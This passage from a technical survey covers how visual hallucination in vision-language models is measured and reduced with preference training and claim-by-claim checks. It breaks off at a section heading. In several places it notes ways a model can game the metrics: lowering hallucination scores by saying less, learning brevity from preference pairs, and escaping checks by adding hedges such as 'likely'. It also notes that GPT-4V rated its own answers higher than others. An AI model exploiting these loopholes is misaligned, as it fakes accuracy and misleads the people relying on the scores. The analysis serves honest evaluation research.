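# Reducing visual hallucination with claim-by-claim feedback from open vision-language models

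## Visual hallucination, how it is counted, and how preference training works

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and forms, and operate software from screenshots. The answers are fluent, but many mention things that are not in the picture. Researchers use the term "visual hallucination" for a statement in the answer that the image contradicts or does not support.

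One family of methods for reducing visual hallucination became well known with *RLAIF-V* (2024), by Yu, Zhang and colleagues. These methods break an answer into single factual claims and have an openly available model check each claim against the image. Researchers then use the results to train the model that wrote the answer, or to pick the best of several answers. Judging these methods depends on how researchers count hallucinations, and they report the counts to more decimal places than the reliability of the counts justifies.

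### Four kinds of error

If a photograph shows a brown dog asleep under a table, with two chairs beside it, a model that mentions a cat has invented an object. "A white dog" gets an attribute wrong, "three chairs" gets a count wrong, and "a dog asleep on the table" gets a relation wrong. "The dog is waiting for its owner" is a less clear case because the picture neither contradicts nor supports it.

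Researchers classify hallucinations in slightly different ways. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses test questions on existence, count, position and colour, which are close to the four kinds above. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) sort object errors into existence, attribute and relation. They add two wider groups, for answers that follow a misleading instruction and for false statements about the world.

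Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* that invented objects become more frequent towards the end of long captions. When they removed the invented objects from the second sentence, later sentences contained fewer new invented objects. A model that writes more therefore has more chances to make mistakes, which complicates every measure described below.

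### Counting wrong objects

No single measure has become standard, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) observes. The oldest one still in wide use is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It uses photographs from COCO, a public collection with labels for 80 categories of everyday object. A program picks out the objects that a caption mentions and compares them with the labels. In the set-up that *Look Carefully* (2026) describes, the model receives 500 random COCO images and a request to describe each in detail. Two rates come out:

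$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Even these definitions vary between papers. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) defines the second rate as above, while the formula in *Look Carefully* divides by the number of sentences instead of captions, which generally makes the rate smaller.

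Object HalBench applies the same idea to detailed descriptions and uses eight differently worded prompts to make the result more stable. Its response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated object, and its mention-level rate is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated.

These object measures have two large gaps. First, they cover only a fixed list of objects. They miss an invented stethoscope, for example, because COCO has no such category. Second, they miss wrong details about objects that are on the list, such as the white dog, the third chair and the dog on the table. *Curing Semantic Drift* (2025) makes the general point that CHAIR is inadequate for errors of position, relation and attribute.

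The other gap is that a model can lower its rate by saying less. Suppose a picture contains twelve listed objects. A model that names nine of them and one that isn't there has a mention-level rate of 10%, and its answer counts as hallucinated. A model that names only three of them scores zero on both rates, though it has left out nine of the twelve objects. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* therefore recommends reporting an F1 score alongside CHAIR. F1 combines the share of mentioned objects that are real with the share of real objects that the caption mentions, so leaving objects out lowers the score.

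AMBER, a larger benchmark, partly addresses the same problem. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) lists four scores for its generative part, which has 1,004 items: CHAIR, the coverage of objects actually present, the share of answers with any hallucination, and the rate of hallucinations that resemble human mistakes. Its discriminative part has 14,216 yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations. Yu and colleagues report only discriminative results and Peng and colleagues report only generative ones, so their AMBER scores cannot be compared.

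Yes/no questions are easy to score, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Vision-Language Models*, find that most benchmarks in the field use them or multiple choice. They also warn that language models can score above chance on these formats without receiving the question. Yes/no questions also test whether a model rejects a suggested error ("Is there a cat?" when there is none), which is a different skill from not introducing errors in a free description.

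### Judging whole answers

MMHal-Bench covers more kinds of error, with 96 questions split evenly among eight types, including attribute, counting, relation and comparison. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, grades each answer from 0 to 6, and a score below 3 counts as a hallucination. GPT-4 does not receive the image. According to *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), it uses a list of objects, a human reference answer and the answer being graded. It can therefore count a true detail as a hallucination if the list omits it.

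MMHal-Bench is also small. With 96 questions and a hallucination rate near one third, the standard error is about five percentage points. The open model Qwen2.5-VL 7B hallucinates in 31.6% of its answers according to *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) and in 39.6% according to *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025). Many of the improvements reported on this benchmark are no bigger than that eight-point gap. *Measuring the Measurers* (2024) tested whether hallucination benchmarks give consistent results across repeated runs and parallel versions of a test, and found problems with both reliability and validity.

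MHumanEval uses human annotators instead of an automatic grader. They mark whether each answer contains a hallucination, across 146 samples: 50 from Object HalBench and the 96 from MMHal-Bench. Human judgment makes the MHumanEval score the most credible in the RLAIF-V results. Yu and colleagues collected only response-level labels to limit the cost, so an answer with one hallucination counts the same as an answer with six.

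The same team built RefoMB to grade free-form answers automatically and reliably. It has 120 images with three instructions each, on tasks from fine-grained perception to creative writing. For each image, annotators corrected and extended a machine-written draft into a thorough description, averaging 706 words. GPT-4 uses this description to compare the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model with image input, and judges which has fewer hallucinations and which is more helpful overall. The tested model receives a win rate for each criterion, with GPT-4V itself at 50% by construction.

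Yu and colleagues compared the two automatic graders on 100 pairs of answers from each benchmark. Human annotators agreed with 96 of the RefoMB grader's decisions and 85 of the MMHal-Bench grader's. That gap is too wide to be explained by chance, but Yu and colleagues designed one of the two benchmarks. A win rate also measures only whether a model beats a particular 2023 system, not how often either is wrong.

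HallusionBench tests for a different weakness, answering from what is usually true instead of from the picture. It has 346 images and 1,129 questions, arranged in control groups so that answers to related questions reveal when a model is not using the image. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) gives the original results, in which GPT-4V got both questions of a pair right 31.42% of the time and every other model tested scored below 16%. HallusionBench does not measure what a model invents when it describes a scene freely.

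### Which benchmarks still separate models

Most of these tests date from when LLaVA 1.5, an open model from 2023, was the usual starting point. The table compares LLaVA 1.5 and GPT-4V with five open models from 2025. The figures for LLaVA 1.5 and GPT-4V come from Yu and colleagues, and the rest come from *MiniCPM-V 4.5*. The first three columns are hallucination rates, where lower is better.

| Model | Object HalBench, answers (%) | Object HalBench, mentions (%) | MMHal-Bench, answers (%) | HallusionBench score (higher is better) |
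|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5 | 27.8 | 63.5 | – |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 7.3 | 28.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 13.7 | 7.7 | 31.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 17.0 | 8.9 | 38.2 | 54.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 11.3 | 6.5 | 24.3 | 49.9 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 12.3 | 6.4 | 22.9 | 63.2 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 8B | 9.3 | 5.2 | 19.4 | 61.2 |

Object HalBench has little room left to show improvement. Small open models from 2025 do about as well on it as GPT-4V did, and at mention-level hallucination rates of 5 to 9%, some of the remaining errors may be labeling mistakes. Yu and colleagues had already described common-object hallucination as mostly eliminated in 2024. POPE, a widely used set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, has the same problem. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025) call it increasingly outdated in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language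 Models?* They built harder questions by choosing absent objects that suit the particular image and by attaching false descriptions to objects that are present, and the precision of current models fell by 9 to 23%.

Models have more room to improve on MMHal-Bench and HallusionBench. The HallusionBench scores in the table are not comparable with GPT-4V's 31.42%, because the benchmark has several measures. Peng and colleagues report that LLaVA 1.5 answers 46.86% of single questions correctly, which is much easier than getting pairs right.

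Vision-language models still hallucinate, even when they score low on the old tests. In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a new set of 2,170 questions, on which Qwen2.5-VL 7B hallucinated in 9.5% of the existence items and about 27% of those on attributes and relations. Its successor, Qwen3-VL 8B, did slightly worse on all three. They also found that hallucination rates based on whole answers make models that give longer answers look worse. Gemini looked worse than GPT on such a rate, but was not substantially more prone to fabrication when they split the answers into claims and scored each one.

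### Learning from pairs of answers

Most of the methods in this family change a model through preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same image and prompt, one marked as better. The standard way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), and Peng and colleagues give its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, in a form equivalent to this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

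- $x$ is the input, the image and the prompt together; $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $D$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy model, the one in training, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes answer $y$ to input $x$, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens (word pieces) in $y$.
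- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy model from before training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss ties the policy model to the reference.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1; $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The function $g$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The loss falls when that growth is larger for the preferred answer than for the rejected one.

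Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Yu and colleagues use, and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, making the rejected answer more likely. At the start of training, the policy model is identical to the reference, so $g$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. After some training, the policy model's log-probabilities are −36 and −44. The preferred answer has gained 4 and the rejected one has lost 6, a gap of 10, so the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times 10) = 0.313$.

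The result depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so −42 and −50 would give the same 0.313, although the model would then be less likely than before to write either answer. Whether an answer is true affects the formula only through the choice of $y_w$. If the preferred answers happen to be shorter, the model learns to be brief along with whatever it learns about accuracy, and brevity by itself improves the object measures.

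Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of fixed pairs. The model writes new answers, each answer receives a reward, and the update makes answers with high rewards more likely. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reward usually comes from a separate model trained on preference judgments, and the algorithm limits how much a single update can change the model being trained. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and measures how far each reward is from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 3, 1, 1 and 3 become +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO therefore doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward. Li and colleagues consider GRPO with rule-based rewards the strongest trend of 2025 and 2026, and DPO and PPO still important foundations. The developers of MiniCPM-V 4.5 combined two of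 these methods, running GRPO first and then DPO on pairs from claim checks.

### Who decides which answer is better

DPO needs someone to mark the better answer, and reinforcement learning needs someone or something to set the reward. People can do both, and Li and colleagues describe a human-annotated collection of 120,000 comparison pairs. But to judge a long description carefully, people have to check every detail against the picture, and repeat this when a new model makes different mistakes.

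A strong proprietary model is faster. In 2023 and 2024 that meant GPT-4V, a closed model that charged by use. Yu and colleagues object that this approach passes on a stronger model's ability and doesn't show what to do when no stronger model is available. GPT-4V was also not very reliable at judging images. On MHumanEval, 45.9% of its own answers contained a hallucination, and the RefoMB team decided against using it as a grader because it kept misjudging which objects were present and how many. By mid-2025 OpenAI was phasing it out, as *Curing Semantic Drift* mentions, which makes work that depends on its labels hard to repeat.

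Open models avoid the fees and closed access of proprietary models, and at least one large developer relied on them by late 2025. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Qwen3 as judges in reinforcement learning. But those judges compare each answer with a known correct one, which a free description of a photograph usually lacks. Without a reference answer, an open model from 2024 gave poor feedback when it graded a long answer as a whole, but a single short claim is much easier to check.

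## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one (from 2023)

Researchers took the claim-by-claim check from text-only fact checking. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how much of a machine-written biography was true, and found whole sentences too coarse to judge. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. If annotators could label a sentence "partly supported", they would disagree about where to draw the line. If any error made a sentence score zero, a sentence with one slip would score the same as one that was wrong throughout.

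They therefore broke each biography into atomic facts, also known as atomic claims: short sentences that each carry one piece of information. The score is the share of these that a chosen source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in } y}$$

Here $y$ is the answer and the source is Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over the prompts it answers. Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people and scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, at 71.5%.

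The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, restates all three. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these assumptions. An image easily meets the third. The first is harder to meet, since people can disagree about whether a man in a photograph looks tired. Under the second, an invented person lowers a caption's score no more than a wrong shade of blue.

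Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. A language model received a claim along with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and a program compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. The best variant for each system came within two points of the human score. That accuracy applies to the overall score, not to single verdicts. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller open model did, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, so its overall scores were too high. The smaller model erred in both directions, and its mistakes largely cancelled out. A method that compares two answers has perhaps a dozen verdicts on each, too few for errors to cancel reliably.

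### From Wikipedia to the image

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FAITHSCORE*, put the image in the place of Wikipedia. Their metric, FaithScore, has three steps.

First, ChatGPT splits the answer at its punctuation marks and labels each piece as descriptive or analytical. In one of the paper's examples, "The image features a white bird" is descriptive and "which is likely a swan" is analytical. Biographies consist mostly of checkable statements, but answers about images also contain guesses and commentary. Analytical pieces skip the remaining steps. They made up nearly half the pieces in the answers that people annotated.

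Second, ChatGPT breaks the descriptive pieces into claims about entities, relations, colours, counts or other attributes. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it becomes five claims: there is a couch, there is a cat, the cat is lying on the couch, the couch is red, and the couch is velvet.

Third, a visual entailment model, which judges whether an image supports a sentence, gives a verdict on each claim. Most of the models that Jing and colleagues tried were built to answer questions about images, so the prompt states the claim and then adds "Is this statement right according to the image? Please output yes or no." The score is the average verdict:

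$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} w_i^j \, s(e_i^j, I)}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} n_i}$$

$C$ is the number of kinds of claim (five), $n_i$ is the number of claims of kind $i$, and $e_i^j$ is the $j$-th of them. $s(e_i^j, I)$ is 1 if the verifier finds that image $I$ supports the claim and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_i^j$ can make some claims count for more, but Jing and colleagues set them all to 1, so the score is the share of supported claims, as in FActScore. They also define a sentence-level score, the share of descriptive pieces without any hallucination.

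### A caption taken apart

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog asleep under a wooden table, and two chairs without cushions beside the table. A model writes: "A brown dog is asleep under a wooden table. Three chairs stand beside the table, and one has a red cushion. The dog is probably waiting for its owner."

Splitting the answer at its punctuation gives four pieces. The last is analytical, so it is excluded. The other three yield twelve claims, each shown here with a plain question. FaithScore would instead keep each claim unchanged and add its fixed question.

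| Claim | Kind | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog. | entity | Is there a dog? | yes |
| There is a table. | entity | Is there a table? | yes |
| The dog is brown. | colour | Is the dog brown? | yes |
| The table is wooden. | other | Is the table wooden? | yes |
| The dog is asleep. | other | Is the dog asleep? | yes |
| The dog is under the table. | relation | Is the dog under the table? | yes |
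| There are chairs. | entity | Are there chairs? | yes |
| There are three chairs. | count | Are there three chairs? | no |
| The chairs are beside the table. | relation | Are the chairs beside the table? | yes |
| There is a cushion. | entity | Is there a cushion? | no |
| The cushion is red. | colour | Is the cushion red? | no |
| The cushion is on a chair. | relation | Is the cushion on a chair? | no |

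With a perfect verifier, the caption scores 8/12, or 0.67. The sentence-level score is 0.33, because two of the three descriptive pieces contain an error. The model made two mistakes, but the invented cushion accounts for three false claims and the wrong count for only one. As with the object measures, saying less can raise the score. The caption would score 1.0 without its second sentence. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting the average answer length next to the score.

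### How accurate the steps are

Three annotators reviewed 180 answers from LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two open vision-language models from 2023. ChatGPT classified the 1,382 pieces of text in these answers as descriptive or analytical with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for LLaMA-7B, an open language model. Labeling every piece descriptive would have been correct slightly more than half the time, so LLaMA-7B was of limited use here.

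For the second step, Jing and colleagues had ChatGPT split 100 samples into claims and found that 2% of the claims stated something the text didn't. That figure covers only invented claims, but a splitter can also omit or repeat claims.

For the third step they compared seven verifiers on 1,380 claims that all three annotators had labelled:

| Verifier | Accuracy on LLaVA's answers (%) | Accuracy on InstructBLIP's answers (%) | Overall (%) |
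|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 67.25 | 67.10 | 67.17 |
| BLIP-2 (Flan-T5 XL) | 78.64 | 77.42 | 77.97 |
| OFA-EM (fine-tuned for entailment) | 81.07 | 78.08 | 79.42 |
| OFA | 84.47 | 80.71 | 82.39 |
| BLIP-2 (Flan-T5 XXL) | 82.36 | 83.20 | 82.83 |
| mPLUG | 84.95 | 83.86 | 84.35 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.65 | 84.49 | 85.07 |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because most claims in an answer are true. The human scores for the two models' answers were 0.77 and 0.78. If those are close to the share of correct claims, a verifier that always answered "yes" would be right about 78% of the time. LLaVA did worse, and LLaVA-1.5 was only about seven points better. The annotated answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so even at 85% accuracy, the average answer would receive about 1.7 wrong verdicts.

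FaithScore still followed human judgment more closely than earlier metrics. Its Pearson correlation with the annotators' ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.20 for SPICE, an older caption metric, and 0.17 for CHAIR. A Pearson correlation of 0.48 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ratings unexplained. FaithScore's rank correlations were 0.38 (Spearman) and 0.48 (Kendall), but Kendall's coefficient is normally lower than Spearman's on the same data, so these two figures may be wrong.

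The ratings favour a claim-based metric because annotators marked each claim rather than giving a general impression of the answer. The share of hallucinated claims then determined the rating on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation therefore measures how well the automatic pipeline reproduces human claim checks, not whether those checks capture what people mean by a faithful answer.

Jing and colleagues also ran the verifiers on claims that people had corrected, which removes the errors of the first two steps. The correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.58 with LLaVA-1.5 as the verifier, but stayed close to 0.32 with the weaker OFA-EM. Correcting the claims thus helps most when the verifier is good. On ChatGPT's uncorrected claims, switching from OFA-EM to LLaVA-1.5 raised the correlation by 0.16, more than the corrections did.

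Jing and colleagues then used LLaVA-1.5 to rank six open models, including LLaVA-1.5 itself. It came first with 0.857, ahead of LLaVA with 0.836. A model that checks its own claims may well mark its own mistakes as correct, which could explain such a small lead. GPT-4V and Gemini still scored higher, at 0.879 and 0.887.

### How splitting goes wrong

A verifier of this kind receives the claim and the image without the rest of the answer, so each claim has to make sense alone. One caption in the FaithScore paper mentions a person on a motorcycle "while others are walking alongside the road", and the list of claims includes "There are others", which can't be checked against any image. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) identify lost references as the main bottleneck of HallDetect, their text-only checker.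 When a claim contains a pronoun without the noun it refers to, HallDetect reports contradictions that aren't there.

Other claims still combine several facts. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) presents a method that filters doubtful claims out of an answer, and one of its examples is "There is a dining table with a white plate holding a pizza." That sentence contains three objects, a colour and the relations between them. If the plate were blue, a strict verifier would reject the whole sentence, including the correct mention of a pizza, and a lenient one might answer "yes" because most of the sentence is correct.

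Splitting too finely causes the opposite problem, overlapping claims. From "The two suitcases in the image are black", ChatGPT produced "There are two suitcases" twice. Claims can also overlap without repeating each other. In the example above, the claims about the cushion's colour and position can't be right if the cushion doesn't exist. If the three cushion claims were one, the caption would score 8/10 instead of 8/12. Overlap affects the share of correct claims less than it affects a plain count of rejected claims, because each repeated claim also increases the total number of claims.

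Rewriting claims as questions can cause a program to misjudge negative statements. "There is no cat under the table" easily becomes "Is there a cat under the table?" The verifier correctly answers "no", and the pipeline records a true claim as false. FaithScore avoids this by using a fixed question that leaves the claim intact. Min and colleagues tried generated questions in their text-only work and got worse results, which they attributed to a lack of control over the questions the model wrote.

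Opinions have no stable true-or-false label. In Atabuzzaman and colleagues' printed examples, a claim about "the camaraderie and teamwork among the players" in a baseball photograph counts as false, while a claim that a pizza dinner has "a cozy and inviting atmosphere" counts as true. There is no obvious principle behind the difference. Text has the same problem. Of 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI that Min and colleagues examined, five were subjective.

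A hedged statement causes problems whether the splitter removes the hedge or keeps it. If it turns "which is likely a swan" into "The bird is a swan", a wrong guess is penalized as much as a wrong assertion, so training on these verdicts gives a model no incentive to express doubt. If it keeps the hedge, the claim is nearly impossible to refute. FaithScore treats "which is likely a swan" as analytical and doesn't check it, so a model could avoid the check by adding "likely" to everything.

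Finally, a splitter can drop details, so the verifier never checks them for errors. The pizza caption mentions meat on the pizza, a fork, a knife, two bowls and a bottle, but none of these appear in its six claims.

### How finely to split

Prompts from 2026 address many of these faults, but they conflict with each other. In *Atomic Visual Entailment*, Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026) split short statements about photographs into claims, and their rules differ from those of the other two groups on almost every point.

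| | Atabuzzaman and colleagues | Vethiappan and colleagues | Oukelmoun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a claim | exactly one fact, nothing joined by "and" or "or" | as few claims as will cover the meaning; one event stays whole | as the answer words it, at most 10 claims |
| Pronouns | replace all | replace unclear ones | no rephrasing |
| Hedges | remove | no explicit rule | keep as written |
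| Opinions | leave out | no explicit rule | "factual claims" only, with no further definition |
| Overlap | no explicit rule | forbidden | no explicit rule |
| Material | descriptions of photographs, invoices | single-sentence statements | summaries and other answers based on a text |

*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), on image captioning, splits text into smaller claims than the other papers in this section. Its prompt requires every part of the caption to become a proposition, and the prompt's example splits "He is tall, thin, and pale" into three propositions.

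How a sentence is split affects how much of it is counted as wrong. FaithScore's categories divide "A brown dog is asleep under a wooden table" into six claims. The rules of Vethiappan and colleagues, which keep subject, verb and location together, would probably leave it as one. If the table is in fact plastic, FaithScore counts one claim in six as wrong, while the other method counts the whole sentence as wrong.

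HallDetect's no-rephrasing rule is sensible because a language model that restates an implausible sentence may correct it, and the verifier then checks a claim that wasn't in the answer. Hallucinations are often implausible, so those sentences most need to stay unchanged. But the rule also stops the splitter from replacing a pronoun with the noun it refers to, which probably contributes to the lost references that Oukelmoun and colleagues complain of.

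The quality of open splitting models is less of a concern than it was in 2023. Vethiappan and colleagues had three of them split 100 statements. Qwen2.5-32B added nothing in 98 cases and covered every claim in 96. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B added nothing in 95 and covered every claim in 88. Only one person judged the results, and about 64% of such statements in the test data contain a single claim, so a long caption would be a harder test. Still, splitting no longer requires a closed model such as ChatGPT, and Yu and colleagues used their own splitting model for RLAIF-V in 2024.

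### Whether splitting helps

The most direct evidence for splitting answers into claims comes from *OmniHallu* (2026), which describes a system for detecting hallucinations in several kinds of input and output. For text about images, the full system reached a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the possible labels) of 82.95. Without the splitting step, it judged each response as a whole, and its score fell by 7.9 points to 75.02. Removing the vote among several verifiers lowered the full system's score by 5.3 points.

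Oukelmoun and colleagues report a larger effect for text, though it is harder to interpret. When they used an entailment model to check whole news summaries against the source articles, it detected 51.7% of the summaries with hallucinations. When a language model first split the summaries into claims, the same entailment model detected between 96% and 100%, depending on which language model did the splitting. But precision, the share of flagged summaries that really had errors, fell from 83% to between 58% and 64%. HallDetect, their claim-based method, flags a summary if even one claim looks more contradicted than supported, which by itself raises detection. It also searches the article in chunks of five different sizes, while the whole-summary check used the article in one piece, and Oukelmoun and colleagues call the comparison confounded for that reason. F1 rose on all four of their datasets,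 so something in the combination helps.

Vethiappan and colleagues found the opposite for single sentences. Their task is to decide whether an image supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. They used two open models of 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, without further training, and compared four procedures on 17,901 test items:

- The model judges the whole statement. The best set-up was right on 75.4% of items.
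- The model receives all the claims together, as parts of one statement. This gave 75.7%.
- The model splits the statement itself and judges the parts in the same response. This gave 76.5%.
- The model judges each claim in a separate call, and a rule combines the verdicts: support if the image supports every claim, contradiction if it contradicts any, open otherwise.

The fourth procedure, the closest to FaithScore, was the only one that did worse than no splitting. It corrected 468 items that the whole-statement check got wrong, but got 644 wrong that the check had got right, a net loss of about one percentage point. Statements with one claim stay as they are, so nearly all of that loss must come from the 36% with two or more, where it is roughly 2.7 points. The gain from showing the claims together is too small to rely on, because the two procedures disagreed on 2,367 items and the net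 benefit was around 54, which chance could easily produce.

Vethiappan and colleagues give two explanations. A claim loses its context when it stands alone, and a single wrong verdict can determine the whole result under the combining rule. If a verifier is right about each claim 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three claims right only 73% of the time.

The second explanation is weaker for FaithScore and similar methods, because they count verdicts instead of combining them into one label. One wrong verdict among twelve shifts the score by a twelfth. The texts being split also differ in length. A model can take in a sentence with one or two claims at once, so splitting it helps little, but a single error is easy to miss in a long description with a dozen claims. The results are compatible if splitting helps with paragraphs and slightly hurts with short sentences,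 though none of these experiments tests that by varying how finely the text is split while keeping the verifier and the captions fixed.

Loss of context remains a problem in either case. A pipeline could reduce it by showing the verifier each claim with the sentence it came from, but a mistake elsewhere in that sentence could then affect the verdict.

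## Preference labels from people and from GPT-4V (2023 to early 2024)

Until open models proved useful for feedback, researchers generally assumed that preference labels had to come from people or from a stronger proprietary model. They tried both in 2023. Two projects in spring 2024 then relied less on the stronger model.

### Labels from people

LLaVA-RLHF, by Sun and colleagues, followed the usual method for text models. People marked the better of two answers about an image, producing about 10,000 labels, which Sun and colleagues used to train LLaVA with PPO. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of these labels at $0.50 each.

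In the RLHF-V project, annotators corrected the wrong spans in a model's answer. The corrected text became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. Because the two differ mainly where the model made a mistake, they give a much clearer training signal than a choice between two unrelated texts. Each answer took annotators more work, but RLHF-V needed only 1,400 examples. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench as 12.2%, slightly below GPT-4V's 13.6%. RLHF-V also had the lowest AMBER coverage in that paper's comparison, 46.1%, so some of its accuracy came from saying less.

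### How Silkie used GPT-4V

In December 2023, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, replaced the annotators with GPT-4V. Their dataset is called VLFeedback and the model they trained on it is Silkie. They built the dataset in four steps:

1. They collected 80,258 instructions from nine existing datasets, covering about 65,000 images. The instructions ask for descriptions, reasoning, text reading and answers to medical questions, and some are deliberately misleading.
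2. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of twelve and had each write an answer. The pool contained GPT-4V and eleven open models, including LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-RLHF, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat.
3. GPT-4V rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, and gave a reason for each score. To save fees, one request covered all four answers and all three qualities.
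4. They averaged the three scores. Four answers give six possible pairs, and in each pair the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. They discarded ties.

Averaging gives faithfulness to the image only a third of the weight. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and another scores 3, 4 and 5. The first has the higher average, 4.33 to 4.00, so DPO makes the less faithful answer more likely.

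The answers in a pair also come from different models, so they differ in length, tone and detail as well as accuracy. GPT-4V wrote one of the four answers for about a third of the instructions, so its text appears in roughly one pair in six. It rated its own answers 4.70 on average, compared with 3.98 for the next best model. Its answer was presumably the preferred one in most of those pairs, so part of the training is imitation of GPT-4V.

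The ratings still contained more information than which answer was longest or came from GPT-4V. Li and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the rated pairs. The resulting model, Silkie, scored 3.02 on MMHal-Bench, up from 2.89. The score fell to 2.81 when they always preferred GPT-4V's answer instead, and to 2.59 when they always preferred the longest answer. A gain of 0.13 is too small to rely on with so few questions, but Xiao and colleagues' figures for Object HalBench are more convincing. Silkie's response-level hallucination rate was 25.3%, compared with 36.0% for Qwen-VL-Chat, and its AMBER coverage was slightly higher. Silkie also improved on general tests of perception and reasoning.

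Human corrections reduced hallucination more per example than GPT-4V labels did. Li and colleagues trained the same model on 1,400 human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V and, separately, on 1,400 pairs labeled by GPT-4V. Only the RLHF-V pairs clearly improved the MMHal-Bench result, though they lowered scores on some general tests.

### How well GPT-4V agreed with people

Three annotators compared 100 pairs of answers from the dataset, and GPT-4V agreed with them 83.1% of the time on average. In the extended paper of 2024, Li and colleagues repeated the check on 200 pairs and found 76% agreement. The samples are small enough that chance could explain the difference. In the later check, people also agreed with each other 76% of the time.

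The annotators compared overall quality, and on that task GPT-4V looks as good as a human annotator. People can disagree about which answer is more helpful and still agree on whether there is a clock on the wall, so a 76% ceiling is reasonable for overall quality but would be low for facts about a picture.

Li and colleagues print two examples of GPT-4V disagreeing with human annotators. In one, the question is whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. All the annotators agreed that there was, but GPT-4V scored the correct answer 1 for faithfulness and the incorrect answer 5. It also scored both answers 5 for helpfulness, although they contradict each other. In the other example, GPT-4V preferred a long, rambling description of two cows to a single sentence about a cow and a calf. It identified the long answer's error in calling the picture black and white, but missed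 the ear tags, which the annotators said were invented.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may favour answers that are "verbose yet inaccurate". They also found that the faithfulness scores had nearly the same distribution as the helpfulness scores, and suspect that GPT-4V rated answers as more faithful when they seemed helpful. If so, the ratings measure hallucination less directly than the three separate scales suggest.

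The average score of LLaVA-1.5 13B fell from 3.98 in the first paper to 3.06 in the second, while no other model's average moved by more than 0.15. The extended dataset added only about 2,000 safety instructions, too few to cause such a drop, so something else about that model's answers or scores must have changed.

### Open models as judges of whole answers

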